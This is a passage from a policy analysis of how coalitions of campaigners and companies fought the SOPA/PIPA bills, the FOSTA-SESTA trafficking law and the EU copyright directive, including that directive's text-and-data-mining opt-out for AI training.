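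SOPA drew larger organisations into the opposition. On 16 November 2011 a new group, Fight for the Future, and several older ones organised American Censorship Day, on which sites covered parts of their pages and directed visitors to contact Congress. The blogging service Tumblr alone generated 87,000 phone calls, by the organisers' count. Five days later the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, withdrew its support for SOPA.

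The bill's sponsors made little attempt to divide their opponents. At a House committee session on 15 December, they voted down about twenty amendments that would have weakened it. Reddit users watched the webcast and heard members of Congress cheerfully admit that they did not understand the internet. On 21 December the committee published a list of companies and organisations that supported SOPA, and the next day a Reddit user proposed a boycott of one of them, the domain registrar Go Daddy. Go Daddy dropped its support within a day. The list shrank from 142 names to 124 by the end of the month.

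Reddit announced on 10 January that it would go dark on the 18th. On 14 January the White House said it did not support the bills as written, and that weekend the House sponsors reportedly agreed to drop domain-name blocking. That concession might have won over some opponents two months earlier. Wikipedia joined the blackout on 16 January, after a debate among more than 2,000 of its contributors.

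On the day, Wikipedia's English edition replaced its articles with a warning and a tool for finding one's member of Congress. Google covered its logo with a black bar and collected 7 million signatures. Organisers told Fram that at least 75,000 sites went dark and that people sent 3 million emails. Fight for the Future later counted more than 115,000 sites that had taken part in some way. These are the campaign's own figures, but members of Congress confirmed hearing from many internet users and few supporters of the bills.

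Olson's theory predicts that people with a small stake will leave the letter-writing to others. The protest made writing to Congress easy, since a visitor could send an email in a minute from a page that was already open. It also took away a site people used every day, which showed them what they might lose. But a single email was still unlikely to decide a vote, so many of the senders must have had some other motive, such as anger.

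ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, was tracking where members of Congress stood on the bills:

| Position | Start of 18 January | Early on 19 January |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | (no such category) | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

No member announced new support that day. On 20 January the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, postponed a vote he had planned for the 24th, and Smith put off further work on SOPA.

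The tally overstates how many members changed their minds. Most of the new opponents had said nothing before, and ProPublica relied partly on readers' reports of what members had said. Some members opposed only the current draft, and ProPublica listed one such senator as a supporter because he was still a cosponsor. Neowin found from ProPublica's data that on the evening of 19 January, declared supporters in the Senate still outnumbered opponents by 37 to 22. A year of opposition had also weakened the bills before the blackout finished them off. PIPA was in trouble before the blackout had any measurable effect. While the protest was still under way, the New York Times reported that no one expected the bill to get sixty votes, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2012).

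### Who led attention, and when

*Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) provides the most detailed evidence on that year of opposition. The researchers collected 9,757 online stories about the bills from September 2010 to the end of January 2012. About half came from a search of popular blogs, political blogs and mainstream news sites. Software then followed the links in those stories to other pages that mentioned the bills, and the links in those pages, until it found nothing new.

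The researchers sorted the sources into eleven types, such as technology media, independent groups and government, and mapped who linked to whom each week or month. They treated a link as a sign that the writer thought the source was worth citing, whether or not the writer agreed with it. They checked the maps by reading many of the stories and talking to people in the campaign.

They found that the campaign had three stages. For more than a year, a small set of technology sites and campaign groups did most of the campaigning, with about 30 participants in the first month and nearly 100 by November 2010. Larger organisations, including Reddit, Wikipedia, Mozilla and Google, became active between mid-November 2011 and January 2012. The third stage was the week of the blackout, which produced over 3,000 stories, about a third of the total.

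Techdirt, a small technology news site, received the most links over the whole period, with 337. It was followed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation with 315, Reddit with 281, Wikipedia with 275 and CNET with 274. The New York Times had 78 and Google 64. The leading sites also changed from week to week, and a law professor's blog could matter more than a newspaper for a few days in December.

Prominent sites repeatedly passed on the work of obscure ones, a pattern the researchers call an "attention backbone". In January 2012, for example, Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a critique of the Chamber's $58 billion figure. Few sites linked to it directly, but Techdirt and the Electronic Frontier Foundation did. Reddit users linked to Techdirt's article, and the critique reached a large audience that way. These sites and groups were the entrepreneurs in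 Wilson's terms, and they had spent a year shifting the debate over the bills from "piracy costs jobs" to "internet censorship".

Links are a poor measure of how many people a source reached. Google's petition page received only 52 links but 7 million signatures. The study also left out Facebook, Twitter, private email and meetings, where companies would have done much of their planning, and it could not show what changed a legislator's mind. Benkler had argued for years that online networks would let ordinary people take part in politics, so the result suited his theory. He and his colleagues acknowledge that the case was unusually favourable, because the subject interested technically skilled people and because stopping a bill in Congress is easier than passing one. Their evidence is good on who shaped the online argument and when, but much weaker on what swayed Congress.

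### Grassroots or corporate

The film studios' association said that Google had driven most of the protest. Harris (2012) denied this in *PIPA / SOPA and the Online Tsunami*, written for one of the groups that organised the protest. Fortune's *The secret behind the SOPA defeat* (2012) made a more careful version of the association's argument. It accepted that public anger was the immediate cause of the defeat, but described the fight as mainly between two sets of powerful businesses.

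The author Chris Ruen, a critic of the protest, has the best evidence that it was less spontaneous than it looked. Campaigners, academics and technology companies met at Mozilla's headquarters on 9 November 2011, and one of the meeting's organisers later said that Google and Reddit had taken part. Fight for the Future proposed there that sites block themselves, a month before Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales raised the idea with that site's contributors. Fight for the Future had started with a $300,000 grant and was not legally required to name its donors. Ruen also objects to the group's claims. One of its founders told Reddit users that the film studios' association would soon be able to block "any website", but the bill required a court order and evidence of infringement.

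Ruen shows that professional campaigners planned the protest and sometimes misled people, but not that technology companies were behind them. He cannot trace the grant to a company. His main witness, Holmes Wilson of Fight for the Future, recalled that the people from Silicon Valley said the bill "wasn't even on our radar", so in this account the campaigners recruited the companies.

The dates support that account, since Google blacked out its logo only after Reddit and Wikipedia had committed themselves. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, another of the organising groups, told Channel Daily News that users had dragged many of the companies along and that the companies alone would have lost again, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Godwin (2012), a former lawyer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the foundation that runs Wikipedia, was hardly neutral either, but his argument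 in *Guest blogger* is easier to check. He pointed out that Google had plenty of lobbyists in 2011, yet the bills kept advancing until the public got involved. He also conceded that the protest then helped those lobbyists, who could tell legislators that voters cared.

The protest would have reached far fewer people without some very large sites, but the large platforms did not start it, and they did not lead it for most of the time it lasted. Wikipedia, a non-profit whose contributors decided in public to take part, was as important to that reach as Google. Nobody can say whether the protest would have worked without Google.

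The companies' commercial interest still affected which cause prompted an uprising. Drutman thought such uprisings were almost certainly limited to issues that hit internet companies "where they live", and doubted that anyone could organise one for, say, a fairer tax code.

The way the revolt was organised may also explain why nobody settled. The telephone companies could accept a safe harbour in 1998 and leave the coalition, but in 2012 a few lobbyists could not have accepted a side deal on behalf of millions of Reddit and Wikipedia users. A company that tried to settle would have risked a customer boycott like the one Go Daddy faced.

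### What the win left in place

The defeat left copyright law as it was. Rightsholders kept notice and takedown and the ban on breaking digital locks. Users gained no new rights, and the OPEN Act, the alternative bill from Wyden and Representative Darrell Issa, did not pass either.

Opponents of a bill can defeat it at any stage, so its supporters have to win at every one. SOPA's opponents used this advantage from Wyden's first hold onwards. AI safety advocates who want new laws are in the position of SOPA's sponsors, and a day of public anger would help them less than it helped Wikipedia. They would need public attention to last through drafting, voting and implementation.

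Godwin predicted that the bills would return under better names and with less publicity, and parts of them did. In 2014 leaked Sony emails exposed "Project Goliath", an effort by the film studios' association. According to Truthout, the association had been quietly supporting state prosecutors' actions against Google to get what it had wanted from SOPA while avoiding a public debate in Congress. In December 2020 Congress made large-scale illegal streaming a felony, a narrower form of an idea in SOPA. Senator Thom Tillis introduced the measure on 10 December, Congress added it to a large spending bill, and President Trump signed it on 27 December.

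The campaigners hoped to make their alliance with the platforms permanent. Fight for the Future planned an "Internet defense league", a network of sites that would contact Congress whenever a bill threatened online freedom. But The Connector's *Jan 18, 2012*, an essay looking back on the blackout, notes that the largest technology companies rarely mobilised their users this way again and preferred to hire conventional lobbyists. Campaign groups could still count on the companies when a proposal threatened both, as site blocking had, but they could not choose the issues on which the companies would mobilise their users. Even a shared threat did not guarantee a win, as the fight over the European copyright directive later showed.

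## The 2018 sex-trafficking law: a moral cause with corporate backers

Less than six years after SOPA's defeat, the large platforms' trade association endorsed a bill it had first opposed. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, which President Trump signed on 11 April 2018, narrowed the immunity that section 230 had given platforms since 1996. The act, often called FOSTA-SESTA, combines a House bill (FOSTA) with the Senate's Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA). Trafficking survivors and prosecutors led the campaign for it, joined by Oracle, Disney and other companies, some of which had old disputes with Google.

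### What section 230 protected

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. A person defamed in a letter printed by a newspaper can sue the newspaper, but a person defamed in a user's comment on a website can generally sue only the commenter. A second provision protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. Without such protection, a service that screened posts might be liable for whatever its screeners missed, so its lawyers might advise it not to screen them at all.

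The immunity never covered federal crimes, but it blocked most civil suits, as well as state prosecutions that were inconsistent with it. In practice, only the Justice Department could easily act against a site that helped traffickers.

The test case was Backpage, a classified advertising site that became the largest online market for commercial sex. In 2014 it was sued by three young women whom traffickers had sold through the site from the age of fifteen. A federal appeals court agreed that they had made "a persuasive case" that Backpage had tailored its site to make trafficking easier, but it dismissed the suit under section 230 and said the remedy was legislation. The House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (2018), notes that the women never argued that Backpage had helped to write the advertisements, which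 would have put it outside section 230's immunity. A Senate investigation later found that Backpage automatically deleted words such as "amber alert", the name for a public appeal about an abducted child, from sex advertisements before publishing them.

The old law might therefore have reached Backpage once this evidence was available. But courts had also blocked state laws in Washington, Tennessee and New Jersey. In August 2017 a California judge dismissed pimping charges against Backpage's owners because of section 230, though he let money-laundering charges go ahead.

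### Who endorsed the bill

Senators Rob Portman and Richard Blumenthal introduced SESTA on 1 August 2017 with more than twenty cosponsors. The bill would have let victims sue websites and let states prosecute the sites. *S. 1693, The Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act of 2017* (2019), the Senate Commerce Committee's record of a September hearing, contains testimony from Yvonne Ambrose, whose daughter Desiree Robinson was murdered at sixteen by a man who had found her on Backpage. Ambrose asked the senators to change section 230. A letter of support carried the names of 113 survivors and parents of survivors. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child trafficking, also supported the bill, the first of its kind that it had backed.

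Fifty state and territorial attorneys general asked Congress to go further than SESTA and exempt every state criminal law from section 230. They saw trafficking as the most urgent example of a wider loss of power to prosecute.

The committee printed most of the companies' letters, and Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, published the one from 21st Century Fox. Fortune (2017) also listed IBM as a supporter. The table lists the companies' stated reasons beside their other interests.

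| Endorser | Reason it gave | Other interest |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Even start-ups can now afford software to filter what they host | Was suing Google for $9 billion over its Android software |
| 21st Century Fox | The bill would protect vulnerable people from traffickers | Film studios' long dispute with Google over piracy |
| Disney | The immunity should not cover those who knowingly take part in trafficking | The same piracy dispute, though Disney's own sites also rely on section 230 |
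| CoStar, a property data company | Found Backpage material while investigating the theft of its photographs | Its letter accused a competitor of the theft |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Already worked against forced labour in its supply chain | None obvious |
| American Hotel & Lodging Association | Hotels already train staff to spot trafficking | Hotels compete with home-rental platforms |

The letters prove that the companies endorsed the bill, but not that the interests in the right-hand column were their motive. In *Sex trafficking bill is turning into a proxy war over Google*, Jeong inferred the studios' motive from their history. SESTA did not change the copyright safe harbour, but she suggested that weakening any liability shield would hurt an old adversary and might start a trend in the studios' favour. She found Oracle's support harder to explain, since the bill had little to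 do with its business.

Oracle's rivalry with Google is at least well documented. *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group* (Roberts, 2016) reports that Ken Glueck, who signed Oracle's letter, confirmed that the company was one of several contributors to the Google Transparency Project. During the SESTA fight, that project later published an attack on the bill's opponents, *Google Funds Dozens of Groups Fighting Sex Trafficking Bill* (Tech Transparency Project). Rivalry is therefore a likely motive for Oracle's support, but Oracle might have backed the bill anyway, as Hewlett Packard Enterprise did without any obvious quarrel with Google.

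Likewise, Google's donations to civil liberties groups do not prove that those groups opposed the bill on Google's behalf.

### The platforms drop their opposition

In 2012 the platforms had asked their users to flood Congress with messages. Axios' *Sex-trafficking bill hits a nerve in Silicon Valley* contrasted that campaign with the one against SESTA, when the companies kept quiet and left the argument to trade associations and think tanks. No company wanted the public to associate it with child trafficking. The Internet Association, which represented Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Twitter among others, called the bill "overly broad" in its *Statement On The Introduction Of The Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act*.

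Its lawyer, Abigail Slater, objected in particular to the bill's definition of the crime. SESTA covered "knowing conduct" that "assists, supports, or facilitates" trafficking. An internet provider knows that it connects its customers, and those connections facilitate everything they do online. Under a literal reading of the bill, the provider could be guilty of helping a trafficker it had never heard of. Slater wanted the bill to require actual knowledge of the trafficking and material help with it.

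On 3 November 2017 the committee's chairman, John Thune, produced an amended version. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act* (2018) prints the old and new texts together, and three changes mattered most to the platforms:

- The crime became "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" trafficking, so a company had to know what it was helping with.
- The exception no longer covered civil enforcement under state law, though state attorneys general could sue in federal court under the federal trafficking law.
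- Services kept their protection for removing objectionable material.

The association had won the first half of Slater's request but not the second, because the bill still did not require the help to be material. Techdirt's *Internet Association Sells Out The Internet* (2017) said the amendment fixed "just some" of the problem. Eric Goldman, a law professor who had testified against the bill, thought the third change protected the wrong decisions. He wrote to the committee that services worry about being sued over content they miss, rarely over content they take down, and that SESTA removed their protection for the content they miss.

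The association nonetheless endorsed the bill within hours, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). In the Internet Association's *Statement In Support Of The Bipartisan Compromise*, its president credited "important changes" that would protect "good actors". Politics may have mattered as much as the wording. The Benton Institute's *Major tech-industry group drops opposition to sex trafficking bill* noted that the reversal came days after hostile congressional hearings about Russian-bought propaganda on the companies' sites. According to The Verge (2017), Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, publicly thanked the sponsors, while Google had nothing to add to the association's statement. The Verge found it hard to say what had changed the companies' minds.

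Whatever the reason, the effect resembled that of the 1998 side deal with the telephone companies. The opponents with the most money got a change that suited them and stopped opposing the bill. The American Civil Liberties Union accepted that the amendments made the bill fairer but still opposed it (ACLU, 2017). The Electronic Frontier Foundation also opposed it. Rights groups and some trade associations expressed "significant concern" in a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2017). A second industry group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), praised the changes without endorsing the bill, as CEO Update's *Tech groups give tentative support to bill to reduce online sex trafficking* reported.

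### Two bills become one

In December 2017 the House Judiciary Committee instead rewrote FOSTA around a new crime of promoting or facilitating prostitution. The committee reasoned that prosecutors could prove an intent to promote prostitution much more easily than they could convict a website of advertising sex trafficking. A trafficking conviction required proof that the website's operators knew about a specific victim, and advertisements almost never mention force or a child's real age.

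This version did not include SESTA's broader provision for victims' lawsuits, and two industry groups, the Internet Association and CCIA (2017), supported it. According to Wired's *Are Tech Companies Trying To Derail The Sex-Trafficking Bill?*, some advocates noticed that its wording closely matched a suggestion from Chris Cox, a former congressman who was outside counsel to NetChoice, an advocacy group that Google partly funded.

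On 27 February 2018 the House voted 308–107 to add SESTA's language to its own bill, then passed the combined bill 388–25. The industry may have hoped that the House bill would replace SESTA instead. The Senate passed the combined bill 97–2 on 21 March, according to LegiScan's *US HB1865* (2018). Wyden, who had co-written section 230, offered an amendment under which a service's efforts to find and remove bad material could not count against it in court. Goldman had proposed something similar. Wyden withdrew the amendment before a vote.

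Under the final law, anyone who runs an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution faces up to ten years in prison. The maximum rises to twenty-five years if the case involves five or more people, or if the operator recklessly disregards the fact that the conduct contributes to trafficking. The basic offence does not require that anyone was trafficked, so it covers sites that consenting adult sex workers use. Yet no sex workers' organisation testified at the Senate hearing in September or the House Judiciary Committee's hearing in October.

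### How well the bootleggers-and-Baptists model fits

FOSTA-SESTA outwardly resembles Yandle's alliance. Survivors gave the bill its moral case, and some companies stood to gain if it hurt Google. These companies' endorsements also helped the sponsors, who could point to technology companies that supported the bill when critics said it would wreck the internet.

The corporate backers were not essential, however. The bill had more than twenty cosponsors before the first company letter in the committee's record, dated 30 August, and for more than a year the courts had been asking Congress to act. The companies also gained nothing as direct as a bootlegger's Sunday monopoly. Oracle sold no classified advertisements, so closing Backpage brought it no customers. At most, Oracle and the studios benefited from a rival being weakened or embarrassed.

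The model also explains little about the companies with the clearest influence on the text, which began as opponents. Large platforms obtained a narrower definition of the crime and, for a time, a House bill they preferred. Their smaller competitors were less satisfied. In its statement on the bill's passage, the i2Coalition said that small and medium-sized internet businesses had relied on section 230 and called the bill "well-intentioned but flawed". A firm with thousands of moderators can bear new legal risk more easily than a start-up. That could have given Facebook a reason to support the law, as Stigler's theory would suggest, but nobody has shown that it did.

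### What happened after 2018

Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, to report on part of the law. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) identified at least eleven federal criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who controlled platforms for commercial sex. Prosecutors had used the new offence in only one, brought in June 2020. By March 2021, no court had ordered restitution under it, and a judge had dismissed the only suit for damages under the same section.

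Federal authorities shut down Backpage using older laws. They seized the site on 6 April 2018, five days before Trump signed the bill, and prosecutors in such cases relied mainly on racketeering and money-laundering statutes. The seizure weakens the claim that Backpage could not be closed without a new law, but not the complaint that victims and states could not act for themselves.

The timing also makes the law's effects hard to measure. After April 2018 many sites closed or moved their servers abroad, and buyers and sellers scattered across smaller sites and social media. GAO concluded that it could not attribute these changes to the law or to the seizure alone. The FBI said in a 2019 document that it had become significantly less able to identify and locate victims and traffickers since Backpage closed. Investigators knew the site well, and it had generally answered their legal requests.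 Foreign sites may ignore such requests, and getting evidence through foreign governments can take years.

Sex workers had warned that losing these sites would put them in more danger. Online advertising lets a worker learn something about a client before meeting him, and without it she may have to accept clients she would have turned away. The New Republic argued that GAO's findings helped validate such warnings, and Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) reported that critics were rallying behind the findings. The findings support the prediction that the trade would move elsewhere. They are much weaker evidence about violence or lost income, which GAO did not measure, and any harm that followed the closures could have come from the seizure as well as the law.

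Supporters can reasonably argue that the low number of prosecutions does not mean the law failed. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was still new and that other statutes were working. GAO also counted cases under only one section of the law, and did not set out to count the lawsuits that victims could now bring under the older trafficking statute. If a site closed because its owners feared prison, the law had an effect without producing a case. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had warned in 2017 that other sites would replace Backpage, which was one of its reasons for wanting a general rule. But a count of prosecutions cannot show how much trafficking the law deterred, and sites that moved abroad kept operating.

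Courts then read the law more narrowly than either side had expected. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in a case against Reddit that victims could use the new exception only if the website's own conduct had broken the trafficking law. In 2023 another appeals court rejected a free-speech challenge by the Woodhull Freedom Foundation and others because it read the prostitution offence as covering little more than aiding and abetting a crime.

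The survivors' groups had gained a route to court, more power for state prosecutors and an exception to an immunity that Congress had long been reluctant to change. They could not make the Justice Department use the new offence, stop sites from moving abroad or decide how judges would read the exception. Oracle and the studios had no commercial reason to keep pressing for enforcement. In a letter of 16 March 2018, anti-trafficking groups had urged senators to pass the combined bill and resist amendments (Enough Is Enough, 2018). Five days later Wyden proposed an amendment to give the Justice Department extra money to fight online trafficking. It needed a waiver of the Senate's budget rules, and senators rejected the waiver by 78 votes to 21.

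## The European copyright directive: protest that did not stop the law

In 2019 the European Union (EU) made large platforms directly liable for copyright infringement by their users. More than five million people had signed a petition against the law, and well over 100,000 marched three days before the final vote. Public protest had helped stop SOPA in 2012. That year the European Parliament also rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), an international treaty on enforcing copyright and trademarks, after demonstrations in many European cities.

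The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market in September 2016. A directive sets rules that each member country then writes into its own law. Most of this directive was uncontroversial, but two articles started one of the most intense lobbying fights there had been in Brussels. Protesters knew them as Articles 11 and 13, which became Articles 15 and 17 in the final text.

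### The two disputed articles

Article 15 gives press publishers a right over how online services such as Google News use their articles. The right lasts two years, and publishers must share the income with their journalists. Anyone can still link to an article, and a service can show "individual words or very short extracts" without permission.

Germany and Spain had already tried similar laws. *Copyright Directive* (2018), a study from Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, recounts that Google refused to pay in Germany and stopped listing publishers that had no agreement with it. In Spain it closed Google News. Publishers argued that an EU-wide right would give them more leverage, but 169 academics replied that there was no sign that it would work.

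Article 17 changed when sites such as YouTube are liable for what their users upload. Under an EU law of 2000, a platform was liable only if it knew an upload was illegal and left it up, much as under the American safe harbour. Record labels complained that both laws let YouTube pay too little for music, and called the shortfall the "value gap". Under Article 17, a platform without a licence from a label is liable unless it has made its best efforts both to get one and to keep the label's music off its site. A label that dislikes YouTube's offer can therefore hold out for a better price.

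A platform with millions of uploads can keep out a particular song only by checking them all with software. Opponents called this an "upload filter" and warned that it could not distinguish a parody from a copy. YouTube already had such a filter, Content ID. The European Copyright Society, a network of academics, predicted that a duty to filter would protect YouTube from new competitors, which would have to build or buy a filter of their own. In Stigler's terms, this would be a barrier to entry, though Google did not want the liability that came with it.

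### Two coalitions

Record labels, film producers, publishers and collecting societies (which gather royalties for musicians and writers) campaigned for the directive. So did many artists, including Paul McCartney, as Zampa (2018) reported in *Brussels gripped by lobbying war over copyright law*. Google, Facebook and their trade associations opposed the two articles, as did digital rights groups, the European consumers' organisation BEUC, Wikipedia and many YouTube video makers. By late 2018, according to the EFF, some rightsholders had also come out against Article 17, including Europe's largest sports leagues and film studios.

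Corporate Europe Observatory found that rightsholders had better access to the Commission, although supporters of the directive often described the fight as one between artists and Google's money. It counted 765 encounters on copyright between lobbyists and senior officials from November 2014 to December 2018, and over 93% of them involved corporate interests. IFPI, the recording industry's federation, had 37, the Federation of European Publishers had 27, and Google came seventh with 22. BEUC was the only non-profit campaign group in the top twenty. These counts do not show whose arguments persuaded officials, and the Parliament had no comparable register.

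UK Music, a British industry body, claimed that Google had spent €31 million lobbying on copyright. It reached that figure by adding Google's whole EU lobbying budget for 2017, about €6 million, to the budgets of every association and think tank that Google belonged to. Many of those groups had done little or no work on copyright.

Supporters also said the opposition was "astroturf", meaning a corporate campaign posing as a popular one. Their best evidence was the funding of Copyright for Creativity, the coalition that ran the Save Your Internet campaign. Two-thirds of its money came from the CCIA, a trade association whose members included Google and Facebook. But the coalition disclosed its funders, and every member, including rights groups that regularly fought Google over privacy, could veto its decisions. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the evidence did not support the charge.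 The Observatory, like Copyright for Creativity, receives money from the Open Society Foundation, but much of its evidence comes from public records.

The rightsholders had a less transparent operation of their own. Associations of publishers, record labels and film studios supported Netopia, a website that publicised the astroturf claims and had not signed the EU's lobbying register.

The opponents' more serious weakness was that they wanted different things. Campaigners objected to filters, while YouTube already used one and objected mainly to liability. In 2018 the Council, which represents the member governments, proposed to shield platforms that used the best available filters. That would have suited Google, YouTube's owner, but it would have led to the filters the campaigners were protesting against.

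### From rejection to adoption

The directive's first rapporteur, the member who steers a bill through the Parliament, was Therese Comodini Cachia. In March 2017 she proposed deleting the publishers' right and reducing the need for filtering. She left that summer for the Maltese parliament. Her successor, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, reinstated the publishers' right and toughened the rules for platforms. The legal affairs committee narrowly approved his text on 20 June 2018.

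That would normally have opened negotiations with the Council, but 84 members, led by Julia Reda of the Pirate Party, forced a vote of the whole Parliament. As the vote approached, several language editions of Wikipedia blacked out their pages or ran protest banners. The Parliament refused to open negotiations but did not reject the directive itself, as Hogan Lovells' *European Parliament votes to reject controversial copyright directive proposal* (2018) explained, and members could amend the text in September.

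| Date | What the Parliament voted on | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2018 | Opening negotiations on the committee's text | 278 | 318 |
| 12 September 2018 | An amended text for negotiations | 438 | 226 |
| 26 March 2019 | Whether to consider amendments to the two articles | 312 | 317 |
| 26 March 2019 | The final directive | 348 | 274 |

Voss's September text exempted small platforms and did not mention filters, though it kept the liability that made them necessary. Most Social Democrats then supported it. According to *The Internet is saved?*, an update from the petition's organisers (Save The Internet, 2019), negotiations stalled in January because Germany wanted to exempt small and medium-sized firms and France did not. The two sides reached a deal on 13 February.

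The protests grew as the final vote approached. YouTube's chief executive asked the site's creators to speak out in October, and the company ran advertisements against the directive in November. On 21 March 2019 Reddit, the streaming site Twitch and others displayed protest banners. Two days later, people marched in cities across Europe. DW's *Europe-wide protests over EU copyright reform* (2019) gave a police figure of 40,000 for Munich. In Berlin the organisers counted 30,000 and the police 10,000. Reuter, in *Protests against Copyright Directive*, added up local figures and estimates and reached a total of more than 170,000 across Europe. The Washington Examiner's *Record numbers sign petition against ‘meme’ article* (2019) reported that the petition had passed 5.2 million signatures, a record for the website Change.org.

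On 26 March the opponents lost a motion to consider amendments by five votes. Ten members later said they had meant to vote for it but had pressed the wrong button after a last-minute change to the order of voting. With all the corrections the motion would have passed by 319 to 314, according to CREATe's *Copyright Directive approved at plenary vote*, but corrections do not change a result. If it had passed, the opponents would still have needed a majority to delete Article 17, and the governments would have had to accept the change.

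The governments approved the directive on 15 April, with six voting against it and three abstaining. Those nine countries held more than a quarter of the EU's population, so Germany could have blocked the law by joining them. Instead, it voted in favour and attached a statement that it would try to avoid upload filters when it wrote the directive into German law. Reda told the Parliament that, according to a German newspaper, Germany had accepted the filters in exchange for French support for the Nord Stream gas pipeline, but this remains unproven.

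### Why the protests failed

The directive probably lost some votes because of the protests. Excluding abstentions, support fell from 66% in September to 56% in March, although members were voting on a different text by then.

One explanation for the law's survival is that artists made it popular. SOPA's supporters had kept film stars away from Congress, whereas the directive's supporters put musicians and journalists at the front of their campaign. In *Saving the internet*, Kemmerling tested how well this worked in different countries. He searched three million tweets and 1,010 newspaper articles for words associated with each side's arguments, such as "fair pay" or "freedom of expression". Arguments about artists' pay were far more common in French than in German, and arguments about censorship were far less common. More than 80% of French members of the Parliament voted for the directive,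 while most members from Germany, Austria, Poland and the Netherlands voted against it.

Kemmerling suggests that the French were more willing to believe the artists. In a survey from June 2018, 56% of French respondents thought platforms dealt with illegal content ineffectively, compared with 38% of Germans. The average cultural business had 2.6 workers in France and 6.4 in Germany. German protesters could also argue that the law's real beneficiary was Axel Springer, a large publisher with close ties to Voss's party.

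Kemmerling's word counts are a rough measure because they treat a post denying censorship as an argument about censorship, and French rightsholders wrote many such posts. Two countries also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause. Kemmerling says he has not fully explained why the directive passed, and he thinks party politics and private lobbying played a large part. Germany's Christian Democrats mostly voted for it even though the largest protests were in their country.

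Suspicion of American technology companies also helped the directive's supporters. *The interest group politics of online content regulation* (Heermann, 2023) argues that they turned the opposing alliance of companies and campaign groups into a liability by calling the campaigners "Silicon Valley's useful idiots". Earlier research had found that such alliances do especially well on high-salience issues, so this one should have had good odds. Supporters also presented the law as a defence of European culture and "digital sovereignty", which appealed to both left and right and split the Social Democrats. American film studios had made a similar charge about Google in 2012, but Google was then popular in the United States.

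Some politicians went further and denied that the protesters were real. Jean-Marie Cavada, a French MEP, noted that the campaign's tool did not check addresses and suggested that robots were sending the emails. A tool that PRS for Music, a British collecting society, had set up for its members had the same flaw. By March the charge was much harder to believe, because police had counted tens of thousands of protesters in Munich.

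According to Heermann, the accusations pushed campaign groups to distance themselves from the platforms, and the alliance broke up in late 2018. The Parliament had already changed its mind in September, so the break-up cannot explain that change. The accusations might, because supporters were already making them that summer. Agence Europe's *European Parliament finally adopts its negotiating position on reform of copyright* offered two other possible explanations, the exemption for small companies and the clearer rule on links. All three came within ten weeks, and their effects cannot be separated using the vote totals.

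Parliamentary procedure gave the directive's supporters those ten weeks to revise it. Voss lost the vote in July, made concessions over the summer and won in September. ACTA's supporters could not do the same, because the Parliament can only accept or reject a treaty. SOPA's sponsors in Congress could change their bill, but they offered a real concession only days before the blackout. Farrand (2015) attributes ACTA's failure to its political salience. The directive was also highly salient, at least in Germany and Poland, so public attention alone does not explain why ACTA failed and the directive passed.

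The evidence is strongest for procedure, because the July majority would have ended the matter if there had been no second vote. Procedure does not explain why enough members still supported the directive in March, when they knew how many people opposed it. The most likely reasons are distrust of the platforms and the rightsholders' long-standing access to politicians. But the margin on amendments was five votes, so almost any of these factors could have decided the outcome.

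### How Article 17 became weaker

The opponents did win changes to the text. The European Union's final version of Article 17 does not apply to non-profit encyclopedias such as Wikipedia, open-source software sites or online marketplaces. It also includes several protections for other platforms and their users:

- A platform less than three years old with annual turnover under €10 million only has to seek licences and remove files after a complaint. If it has more than five million monthly visitors, it must also try to stop those files from reappearing.
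- Courts must take account of a platform's size and the cost of the available technology.
- Users can upload quotations, criticism, parody and pastiche, and a person must review disputed removals.
- Countries may not impose a general duty to monitor uploads.

These protections are hard to reconcile with the duty to keep out infringing files. A platform may have to pay the rightsholder if it blocks too little, but usually faces only a user complaint if it blocks a parody.

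Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duty. In April 2022 the court upheld Article 17 but interpreted it narrowly. It ruled that platforms may not use filters that fail to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads, and that they do not have to block material if they would need to make their own legal assessment to know it was unlawful. Poland's lawsuit got the protesters part of what they wanted, three years after they lost the vote.

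### The text-and-data-mining opt-out

Article 4 of the directive drew far less attention, but it now governs much AI model training in the EU. It concerns text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis of text and data to find information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". Mining usually requires copying the works first, which normally requires permission.

The Commission's proposal had allowed copying for text and data mining only by research organisations. Academics said this was too narrow, and Comodini's draft would have let anyone with lawful access to a work mine it. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, was among those that argued mining should not count as infringement at all. Under Article 3 of the final directive, universities, libraries and similar bodies may mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot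 opt out. Under Article 4, anyone may mine works they can lawfully access, including for profit, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right. For material on the public web, the reservation should be machine-readable.

Article 4 therefore puts the burden on the rightsholder, whereas Article 17 puts it on the platform. YouTube has to seek a licence for a song its users upload, but a company collecting web pages to train a model may copy them unless the owner has objected. A newspaper can add an objection to its own site fairly easily. Objecting is much harder for an illustrator whose pictures appear on hundreds of other people's sites. Someone who did not know about AI training in 2021 also had little reason to object before companies copied their work.

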